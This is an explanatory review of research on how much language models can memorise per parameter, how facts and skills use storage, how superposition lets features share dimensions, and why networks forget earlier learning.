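LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original parameters and training a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the random-string test on adapters. They first fine-tuned all 2.2 million parameters of a model and measured 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier 3.83. Adapters on the same model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

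Adapters with about the same number of trainable parameters fell at different points in that range, depending on which layers they were attached to. A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Tan and colleagues found that, among adapters of about 37,000 parameters, those attached to the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those attached to the attention layers stored 2.03. A different method, which trains extra input vectors instead of an adapter, stored only 0.19 with about the same number of parameters.

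In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, an adapter attached to a frozen model with random parameters stored 0.71 bits per parameter, while the same adapter on a pretrained model stored 2.80. Most of the difference arose because the random model's outputs were so small that no change to the adapter could give any token a probability above about 2 percent. At least half of each token's 11 bits were therefore out of reach. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scaled the outputs, the adapter on the random model stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on the pretrained model with the same addition.

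Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower figure of about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their transformers had only roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each training example was a string of four random tokens with one random label, chosen from 115 options. The model had to tell the input strings apart to give the right label, but only the label counted towards the score, whereas every token counts in the random-string test.

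Their training method also differed in ways that probably reduce storage. It constantly pulled the parameters towards zero, randomly switched off parts of the network, and stopped early if the loss no longer improved. Because all of this changed at once, the result does not show how much each part contributed. Song and Ye describe their figures as amounts the models achieved, which leaves open whether other training could store more.

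### Why the constant varies while growth stays linear

| Source | What the network stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Random labels, in a perceptron | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
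| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, all parameters fine-tuned | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, LoRA adapters | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per four-token input | 0.785 |

It is probably a coincidence that the perceptron and the biography experiments both give 2 bits per parameter. Cover's figure is an exact limit for one kind of network, while the biography figure is what a particular kind of training achieved, and transformers store more than that when trained on random strings.

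How much a model stores in training depends on how often each item appears, how much of the model's work the score counts, and whether the architecture lets the parameters affect the output. Training time alone can change the result substantially. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of their small model, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The type of layer matters less when training is long. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the MLP layers and still measured about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 exposures the removal cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

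Across the studies, a model with twice as many parameters stores about twice as much, provided that the design, task and training stay the same. Allen-Zhu and Li found this over a five-hundredfold range of model sizes. In the tiny models, a straight line accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues that also found linear growth in the number of facts that models memorise. Adapters deviate slightly from this pattern. When Tan and colleagues doubled an adapter's parameters by raising its rank, a setting that controls its size, it stored about 2.2 times as much.

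One result seems to conflict with linear growth. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that the smallest width at which a transformer memorises a dataset perfectly grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The number of parameters grows faster than the width, though. And if each item brings a fixed amount of new information, the counting bound rules out logarithmic growth in the total number of parameters beyond some point. The result may therefore hold for the sizes tested but not for all sizes.

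### Whether current models are full

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 to 25 billion bits (1.8 to 3.2 gigabytes). This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models. The largest had half a billion parameters in the biography tests and 20 million in the random-string tests.

It is hard to say how much human knowledge would fit into that space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate from word counts that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and that a model of this size could therefore hold all of it. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates concern different collections, but the more than hundredfold gap between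 them suggests how uncertain such figures are.

The comparison with training data is more reliable. At the higher rate, the model mentioned earlier, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. Storing one of the random tokens from the experiments takes 11 bits, so the model could memorise about 2.6 billion of them, or one for every 5,700 tokens in its training data. Ordinary text takes fewer bits per token because it is more predictable, but the model would still have to leave out nearly all the details of the text it was trained on.

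A model can be trained on far more data than it could ever store and still have unused capacity. Most details in a large collection of text appear only a few times, and models are slow to store such rare details. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, worth 26.4 bits each, in the data for an ordinary fine-tuning run that made three passes over the data. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared in one training example, 18.9 bits if it appeared in four, and 23.8 bits if it appeared in sixteen.

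No one can directly measure how much of its capacity a commercial model uses. The random-string method requires knowing exactly how much information the training data contain, and experimenters don't know this for real text. The indirect evidence is mixed. Morris and colleagues note that developers can round the parameters of language models to fewer than 2 bits each and keep much of the models' usefulness. By the counting bound, a rounded model holds fewer than 2 bits per parameter, so whatever makes it useful must fit within that limit. But the rounding may destroy rare facts that ordinary tests don't cover.

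A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens gets almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. That is more than ninety times 20, the top of the range that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Since very long training brings small models close to saturation, some current models may be nearly at capacity. But tokens per parameter is only a rough guide, because extra data that mostly repeats regularities the model has already learned adds little that needs storing.

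The numbers are much clearer for a single round of fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, which raised accuracy on new problems from 77 percent to about 95 percent. They compared how well it predicted the answers it had trained on with how well it predicted new ones, corrected for chance differences between the two sets, and found that it had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples. When they trained the same adapter by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model's own correct answers, it reached about the same accuracy and stored about 57 bits. These counts exclude whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, but at 2 bits per parameter it could have stored more than 4 million bits.

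## Whether facts and skills use up storage alike

Arbitrary facts take up storage in proportion to their number, while a procedure such as addition covers endless cases with one short rule. A limit on storage therefore restricts what a model can remember much more directly than what it can work out. In practice, though, some models store the same facts twice, and some fail to learn a simple procedure because it is too rare in their training data.

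### Arbitrary facts and short rules

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a study by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, calls a fact incompressible if nobody can derive it from other facts or from regularities in language. One example is the year a university was founded. If we know only that it was founded in the last 500 years or so, there are about 500 possible answers, so storing the year takes log2(500), or about 9 bits. Storing a thousand such years takes about 9,000 bits.

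Addition doesn't require storing each answer separately. There are a million ways to pick two numbers from 0 to 999, and their sum can take 1,999 values, so each sum takes about 11 bits to store. A model that stored every sum as a separate fact would need 11 million bits, or about 5.5 million parameters at 2 bits each. For numbers up to 9,999, it would need about 1.4 billion bits. The method children learn at school needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and these stay the same however long the numbers are.

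A correct answer does not show whether a model remembered it or worked it out. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the 31 digits of 2^100. A model that later produces these digits may have memorised them or done the multiplication, and we can only find out which by testing it on new problems. Most real skills also combine remembering with working things out. Gu and colleagues point out that solving mathematical problems requires remembering theorems, definitions and techniques.

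### Obscure facts at a fixed size

If facts are incompressible and skills are not, better training should let a model of a given size hold more skill but not more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many are about when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Bojie Li excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, and later dropped 89 that were ambiguous or wrong.

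Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token, which agrees with the earlier finding that inactive experts also store facts.

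Part of this regularity comes from the design of the test. Bojie Li sorted questions into levels using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Since every level has about the same number of questions, scores would rise in fairly even steps with model size from this sorting alone.

The trend over time is more informative. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual recall scores rose by only 0.13 points a month for models of a given size, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. But scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. On SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, scores rose by 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had published scores.

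According to an earlier estimate, known as the densing law, ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to obscure facts, scores on the 1,400 questions would have risen by about 1.3 points a month, ten times the measured rate.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, by two other researchers, re-ran the first version of the study and found serious faults. About 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the study's code scored models differently from its stated method. Correcting both lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has not disclosed, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the lack of progress over time appeared in every check, including one that left out the models used to sort the questions.

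Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, replied that his own AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, as a test of the agent. He conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The figures above come from the revised version, which gives a 90 percent range that extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. A model that scores like a typical 100-billion-parameter model could therefore have between about 31 billion and 320 billion parameters.

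Incompressibility alone does not explain why the scores stayed flat. A founding year takes 9 bits in any model, but a model with spare capacity could still store more founding years if its training improved. Either these models had little room left for such facts, or developers did not try to teach them more, and the study does not show which. A commenter on the re-check doubted that training models on very obscure knowledge is worthwhile.

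The gains on reasoning tests also have more than one possible explanation. The obvious one is better procedures, but Bojie Li notes that well-known tests tend to end up in training data. According to the re-check, developers may also have raised ability per parameter simply by using more computation on small models.

Reasoning before answering does little for obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 30 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, helping most on moderately obscure questions and not at all on the most obscure. So reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it cannot supply one it never learned, such as a founding year.

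### More computation with the same storage

If procedures depend more on computation than on storage, a model should get better at them when it computes for longer with the same parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. An ordinary language model passes each token through its stack of layers once, while a looped model repeats the pass through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. Looping multiplies the computation but adds almost no parameters.

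In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. To name the home country of a company's founder, for example, a model has to recall who the founder is and then where that person comes from. One likely reason looped models do better is that a second pass through the layers lets them look up the second fact once they have the first.

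Zhu and colleagues also trained two looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks, these matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller looped model can store 2.8 billion bits of knowledge and the ordinary model it matched can store 8 billion, so most of these benchmarks probably don't require the extra storage. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because other developers trained the ordinary models differently.

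### When the data exceed a model's capacity

Unlike random strings, ordinary text has patterns that a model could use in place of stored details once its capacity is full. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated their capacity experiment with deduplicated 64-token passages from the web.

To separate what a model remembered about particular passages from what it had learned about text in general, they compared each model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model's predictions and 150 with the smaller model's, the smaller model has memorised 50 bits about that passage. Anything the reference model predicts equally well counts as general knowledge.

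As the datasets grew, the models at first memorised more in total. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised particular passages less and predicted new text better. Models trained on the largest datasets could still continue some training passages word for word when given the beginning. They did this about as often with passages they had never seen, so their success came from general patterns of language.

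Morris and colleagues found that the loss on new text went through double descent, in which it falls, rises and then falls again. The loss rose as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the dataset was larger than that.

They offer one theory of why this happens. A model that has no room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, and it can share only what they have in common. Suppose a model has room for a thousand sums. If the training data contain a thousand sums, it can memorise them all. If the data contain a million, memorising gets 99.9 percent of them wrong, while the rule for addition gets them all right and takes up less room, so training that lowers the loss favours the rule.

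The experiment's results are consistent with this theory but do not establish it. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on a larger dataset sees each passage fewer times and so has less opportunity to memorise it. The measure may also miss some memorisation, since it counts memorisation only where the small model beats the stronger reference model. Each dataset also had its own model, so the experiment did not follow a single model as it replaced details with patterns.

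Still, they are evidence that a model can keep improving when it has more data than it can store, as long as the data contain patterns that take up less room than the details they replace. Founding years may have no such pattern, in which case a full model has to leave some of them out.

### What gets left out

The training mixture affects which facts a model fails to learn. Gu and colleagues trained models on a mix of web text and invented biographies. When 320,000 biographies made up 20 percent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Too little repetition is an unlikely explanation, since 1,000 exposures were enough for models trained only on biographies to reach their storage capacity. Accuracy began to rise when biographies made up more than 30 percent of the data.

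The same thing happened with a procedure. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, removed every page that contained the word "slope", and inserted worked examples of how to calculate the slope between two points. Each coordinate was a whole number from 0 to 99, which allows 99 million problems, but one short formula solves them all. Small models still failed to learn it, and so did a larger one when the mathematical pages made up too little of the data. A model can therefore fail to learn a procedure that needs little storage if learning it would barely reduce the total loss.

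One theory treats training as a choice of what to store in limited capacity, so a fact is worth storing only if it appears with at least a certain frequency. This minimum falls as models grow. In experiments with biographies that appeared at varying frequencies, doubling a model's size lowered the minimum by a factor of about 2.2.

A minimum frequency for each fact could also explain a pattern in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. For the most prominent institutions and places, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right year only 47 percent. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Texts about a famous bridge nearly always give its name but seldom say when it opened, so fame helps a model learn the name much more than the year.

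If frequency is the obstacle, a model can learn more facts when it is shown fewer of them, each more often. Gu and colleagues found that a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they discarded half of the biographies and showed the rest twice as often, its accuracy rose to about 37 percent. In another experiment, they added real Wikipedia biographies shortened to the name, birth date and occupation. The model then learned up to 20 times as many facts from the same number of tokens.

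Allen-Zhu and Li found an even larger loss when they mixed useful facts with junk. The useful facts were in biographies that each model saw 100 times, which made up one eighth of the training tokens. The junk made up the rest and consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. The models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models that saw the same useful biographies the same number of times without the junk.

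Allen-Zhu and Li note that the models learned almost nothing about the junk people, who appeared far less than once each on average. Longer training also recovered most of the loss. Both findings suggest that the junk did not take up the space. The table gives the amount of useful knowledge stored, relative to training with 100 exposures and no junk.

| Junk in the training data | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
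|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times less |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | The same |
| 100 million people, useful texts labelled | 100 | 2 times less |
| 100 million people, useful texts labelled | 300 | The same |

The label was a special token at the start of every useful biography, much like a web address at the top of a page. Without any explanation of its meaning or any increase in the models' capacity, it cut the loss in stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. So the junk data mainly slowed learning, perhaps because the models could not distinguish names worth remembering from names that would never recur.

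Another experiment supports this reading. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained small models on English text mixed with other material that used a separate set of tokens, so the two were easy to tell apart. Models whose other material was random noise learned English as efficiently as a model trained on English alone, but those given Russian stopped improving at English at a worse level. Noise contains little that a model can learn, so it used little capacity, whereas Russian has a lot of structure to learn and competed with English for capacity.

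This may also be why extra training helped much more in one study than in the other. Unlike web text, the junk biographies contained nothing that would lower the loss on future text, so with enough repetition the model learned the useful facts.

### The same facts stored twice

In principle, a model that knows a fact in one form should need very little extra storage to give it in another. Howe and Wingate tested whether trained models achieve this saving. They invented 15,000 people and wrote the facts about them both as short biographies and as questions with answers. They trained models with 35 million parameters and measured how many facts each could recall when completing a biography.

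A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8 percent. A second model, trained on both biographies and direct questions with a separate set of tokens for each format, recalled 51.5 percent. It scored about zero when tested in one format on facts it had seen only in the other, so it was storing each format separately. A third model, trained on both formats with ordinary shared tokens, recalled only 18.8 percent. The second and third models answered nearly all of the direct questions correctly, so the loss was almost entirely on the biographies.

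The drop from 83.8 to 51.5 percent would be expected if the second format took up storage without adding new facts. The further drop to 18.8 percent suggests that the formats also interfered with each other when they shared tokens. Howe and Wingate think the questions did better because they are less ambiguous. Each question calls for one particular fact, while a biography can continue in several ways.

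Another experiment suggests that the waste comes from training, not from a lack of capacity for a shared solution. Howe and Wingate trained models on ordinary web text in two to eight versions, identical except that each version used its own token for every word. Models trained on more versions learned more slowly and stopped improving at a higher loss, at sizes from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. But when all the tokens for a word started training with identical parameters, the penalty disappeared. The models could therefore treat all the versions alike, but ordinary training from a random start did not produce that solution.

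Howe and Wingate tried to show models the connection by adding training examples that gave the same passage in two versions, one after the other. The models soon learned to convert one version into the other almost perfectly, but with two versions, the penalty on predicting ordinary text did not shrink. It did shrink with eight versions and enough paired examples, though Howe and Wingate could not explain why.

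These were mostly small models, and the versions had none of the shared words and spellings that help connect real languages or formats. Larger models trained on natural text may avoid more of this duplication. But the results mean that a full model may be storing several copies of the same knowledge, in which case better training could make room for more without adding parameters.

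## How features share a network's dimensions and disturb one another

The bits-per-parameter figures give the total a network can store, but not how learning more affects what it already stores. Research on superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, explains part of this effect. If the network is wide enough, adding a feature makes many others slightly less accurate without displacing any, but a narrower network leaves some features out.

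### Features as directions

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. This list defines an arrow in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". According to a common hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space. For a French text about a dog, the network adds an arrow in the French direction to one in the dog direction. A later layer can detect the mention of a dog by measuring how far the combined arrow extends in the dog direction.

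If the two directions are perpendicular, the French arrow has no effect on this measurement. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all perpendicular to one another. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, no third line can be perpendicular to two lines that already cross at a right angle. Far more directions fit if the angles only have to be within a fixed tolerance of 90 degrees, and the number that fits grows exponentially with m.

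The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the French and dog directions overlap by 0.1, every French text that doesn't mention dogs still produces a reading of 0.1 for dogs. Researchers call this false reading crosstalk or interference. It is an error in the reading of a single feature, and may be too small to affect how well a model does a task.

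*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, two features sharing one dimension. The network adds 1 if the first feature is present and subtracts 1 if the second is. A total of 1 means the first feature, −1 means the second, and 0 means neither. This fails only when both are present, because the total is again 0 and the network misses both. Suppose each feature is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the other. In 10,000 inputs, both will be present about once, so sharing causes about two errors. Reserving the dimension for the first feature would mean missing the second about 100 times. If each feature were present in half of all inputs, sharing would have no advantage. Superposition therefore works best with sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

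### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this kind of sharing by itself. Their network compresses a list x of n feature values into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A slightly negative offset lets ReLU remove small positive crosstalk too, but it also weakens the true readings a little.

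In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

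Elhage and colleagues also studied what happens when a network with one dimension has a second feature to represent. Depending on how sparse and how important the features are, the trained network leaves out the second feature, represents both in the same dimension, or represents only the second. The second feature displaces the first when the features are active often and the second matters more. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

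### Why crosstalk falls as width grows

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used almost the same toy network to find out how the loss depends on width. Feature i appears in an input with probability p_i, at a random strength between 0 and 2. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, summed over features and averaged over inputs. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Liu and colleagues varied how much superposition the same network used by changing a training setting that shrinks or stretches the columns of W.

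With weak superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest. The loss is then about 4/3 (the average squared strength of an active feature) times the sum of the ignored features' frequencies p_i. If p_i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1) as the network widens. For α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 29 percent.

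With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes mainly from crosstalk between features. The loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width about halved the loss. This held for three very different patterns of feature frequency, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The loss was also lower than with weak superposition at the same width.

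The explanation is geometric. If ν directions lie in a space of m dimensions, and ν is larger than m, the largest overlap between any two of them (ignoring its sign) is at least

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

For three directions in a plane, this gives 1/2, the overlap between any two of three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart. When there are many more directions than dimensions, κ is close to 1/√m. The mean squared overlap also cannot be lower than κ².

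Pythagoras's theorem helps explain why squared overlaps are about 1/m. The squared overlaps between any direction and m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The bound means that even the best arrangement of very many directions can hardly improve on this average. Since the loss counts squared errors, crosstalk adds to it in proportion to the squared overlap, and hence to 1/m.

At a width of 4,096, a typical overlap is about 1/64, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. One active feature therefore causes a false reading of about 1.6 percent of its own strength on an unrelated feature. Doubling the width to 8,192 halves the squared overlap, which reduces the overlap to about 1/91. Crosstalk also adds up when many features are active at once. With 100 equally strong features and random signs at a width of 4,096, the false readings partly cancel, but their sum is still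 typically about 10/64, or 16 percent of one feature's strength.

Training spreads the overlaps unevenly. In the toy networks, the most frequent features had nearly perpendicular directions, with squared overlaps close to κ². Up to about m²/2 features can have such directions, or about 8 million at a width of 4,096. The rarer features shared the remaining space and overlapped much more, in some cases so completely that they were almost indistinguishable. If frequencies fall steeply, with α above about 1.5, these rare features also change the loss's scaling exponent to about 2(α − 1).

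### The test on language models

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. The last matrix in a language model, called the head, has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, often more than fifty thousand directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had its own direction, and the mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, although the data were noisy.

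They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + constant,

with the same C and a throughout but a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to measure scaling laws, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

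Shi and colleagues object that these measurements support an interpretation of the head but "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". The objection is fair because other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parameters do the same job with independent errors. Averaging these errors also makes the loss fall as 1/m, though Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than their task requires. Most other theories trace scaling laws to the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) describes the mainstream view that models learn frequent features or skills first and that the frequencies of the remaining ones determine how fast the loss falls.

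Wider models usually have more layers too, so an exponent fitted to width alone may partly reflect depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) fits separate terms for width and depth to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. This makes the 1/m relationship between loss and width more credible, but it doesn't establish that crosstalk is the cause. A stronger test would measure crosstalk inside a model and use it to predict how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change.

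### What an added feature does to the others

In the toy model, whether some features displace others seems to depend on the network's width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active in a typical input. Narrow networks represented some features well and ignored the rest, even though all were equally useful. The number of ignored features fell steadily as width increased, and was zero above a critical width.

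This happens because ignoring a feature costs the same at any width, while representing it causes crosstalk that shrinks as the network gets wider. The critical width is roughly proportional to E × log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E the average number active at once. Well above it, the average error per feature is roughly proportional to

E² / (n × m) × log(n/E).

We can use this formula to estimate the effect of adding one feature. Going from 10,000 features to 10,001, each as frequent as before, raises E from 50 to 50.005 and the average error per feature by about 0.01 percent. The network represents the existing features slightly less accurately but doesn't drop any of them. Doubling the number of features would double both the error per feature and the critical width, so a network that had been only just wide enough would start leaving features out. Doubling the width as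 well would bring the error back to its earlier level.

Rare features are at a disadvantage whether a network is narrower or wider than the critical width. When features differed in frequency, narrow networks represented the frequent ones first and the rare ones last. In wider networks, frequent features took up more of the space and had less crosstalk. A network short of capacity would therefore tend to lose rare details before common abilities.

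Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, looked for this pattern in a real language model, Pythia-410M, with a width of 1,024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that searches for directions that are each active in only a few inputs, and found about 28,700 features in one layer. They then trained narrower copies to imitate the model's predictions. According to their theory, a copy with a width of 128 has to drop 88 percent of the features, starting with the least important. The gap between its predictions and the original's was 1.32, compared with 0.59 for a full-width copy. But Sarkar and Deka could read six broad properties from its internal states, such as whether a text was French or legal, with accuracy within three percentage points of the original.

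The experiment fits the idea that a narrowed model loses many fine details before it loses any broad ability, but it does not isolate width as the cause. The narrowest copy had 18 million parameters and the full-width copy had 405 million, so the narrowest copy also had much less storage. The full-width copy did not match the original either, so much of the gap had some other source. Sarkar and Deka did not check which individual features the copies had lost, and recognizing French is much easier than writing it.

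### What the toy model leaves out

Unlike the toy network, which only reconstructs its input, a language model has to turn the text so far into a prediction. Its layers can make errors in doing so even if they represent every feature perfectly. Liu and Gore estimate that when developers make the best use of a given amount of computation, limits on data, width and depth contribute in a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1 to the reducible loss, which is the part that better training or a larger model could remove. On this estimate, limited width accounts for a third of the reducible loss, so crosstalk could account for at most about that much.

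The toy model also concerns width, not capacity in bits. W has a column of m numbers for every feature, so a toy network built for more features has more parameters. The exponential number of available directions does not let a real network exceed the counting bound, because the network needs parameters to specify which directions it uses and what to do with them.

Computing with features can take a much larger network than representing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof about networks that must be able to carry out any task from certain families of simple logical tasks. With fixed depth and parameter precision, the number of outputs such a network can compute grows no faster than m²/log m, which is slightly slower than its number of parameters, which grows as m². The number of sparse features it can represent grows exponentially with m.

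In the main experiments, features also occur independently of one another, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that this correlation changes how a network arranges features. Shi and colleagues cite later work in which overlap between correlated features helped the network reconstruct them.

Each toy network learns all its features in the same training run, so measuring the effect of adding a feature means comparing two separately trained networks, one with the feature and one without it. The comparison shows how much room the features need, but not what happens to features a network has already learned when later training contains only new ones.

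## Whether forgetting comes from lack of room or from the training method

In most experiments that can separate the effects of training method and lack of room, the training method causes more of the forgetting. The network could have held both the old material and the new, but training on the new material alone overwrote the old. The clearest exception is a small language model after very long pretraining, which can't learn anything else without losing some of what it has learned.

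### The addition experiment of 1989

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. It first learned the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. When it got all of these right, they trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within five rounds, and to 1 percent after five more. By the fifteenth round it got none of the first set right.

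Two sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, were in both sets. The network began to get even these badly wrong in the first rounds of the new training, although their answers had not changed.

A second experiment shows that the training method can cause forgetting even when a network has enough room. People who learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example), and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables, forget the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with an extra input that indicated which list they were asking about. When the network learned one list after the other, it lost almost all of the first. When it learned both lists mixed together, it got all the pairs right.

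The mixed training produced a set of weights that gives correct answers for both lists, so a network of this size has room for both. Training on one list at a time used a network with just as many weights but produced a set that works only for the second list. Lack of room therefore can't explain the difference. McCloskey and Cohen also tried networks with more internal neurons, but this did not solve the problem.

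If mixed training fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may be too small or training may not have found weights that would work.

French describes a similar contrast in rats that learned how long to wait for food. Some learned to expect it after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. Relearning the 40-second wait took them as long as switching to 8 seconds had. Other rats learned both waits over the same period and could later switch quickly between them. A rat evidently has room for two waiting times, so if the first group lost the 40-second wait, as French thinks plausible, the loss came from learning the waits one after the other.

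The networks forgot because all their knowledge shared the same weights. Early remedies made the network use different neurons for different patterns. This reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at generalising to new examples, which also depends on shared weights. Another early finding, more relevant to language models, is that networks forget much less when a subject has a regular structure and they have already trained on a random sample of it, because new examples then resemble the old ones.

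### Replay in models with and without spare room

Pretraining a language model again from the start, with the new material mixed in, is usually too expensive. Replay is a cheaper substitute that mixes old or self-generated examples into the new training. Marek and colleagues showed that a model can generate these examples itself. They froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and let it write text, which resembled the text it had learned from. During fine-tuning they added a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on that text. For each position in the text, the penalty is

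Σ p(t) × log2(p(t)/q(t)),

where p(t) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token t, q(t) is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models agree. If the frozen copy gives "cat" 80 percent and "dog" 20 percent, and the model in training now gives each 50 percent, the penalty is about 0.28 bits.

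One of their tests resembles the 1989 experiment. A model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another: adding them, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding them but keeping only the last three digits of the sum. With ordinary training, the model completely lost the earlier tasks as it learned later ones, but with replay of its own examples, it kept all four.

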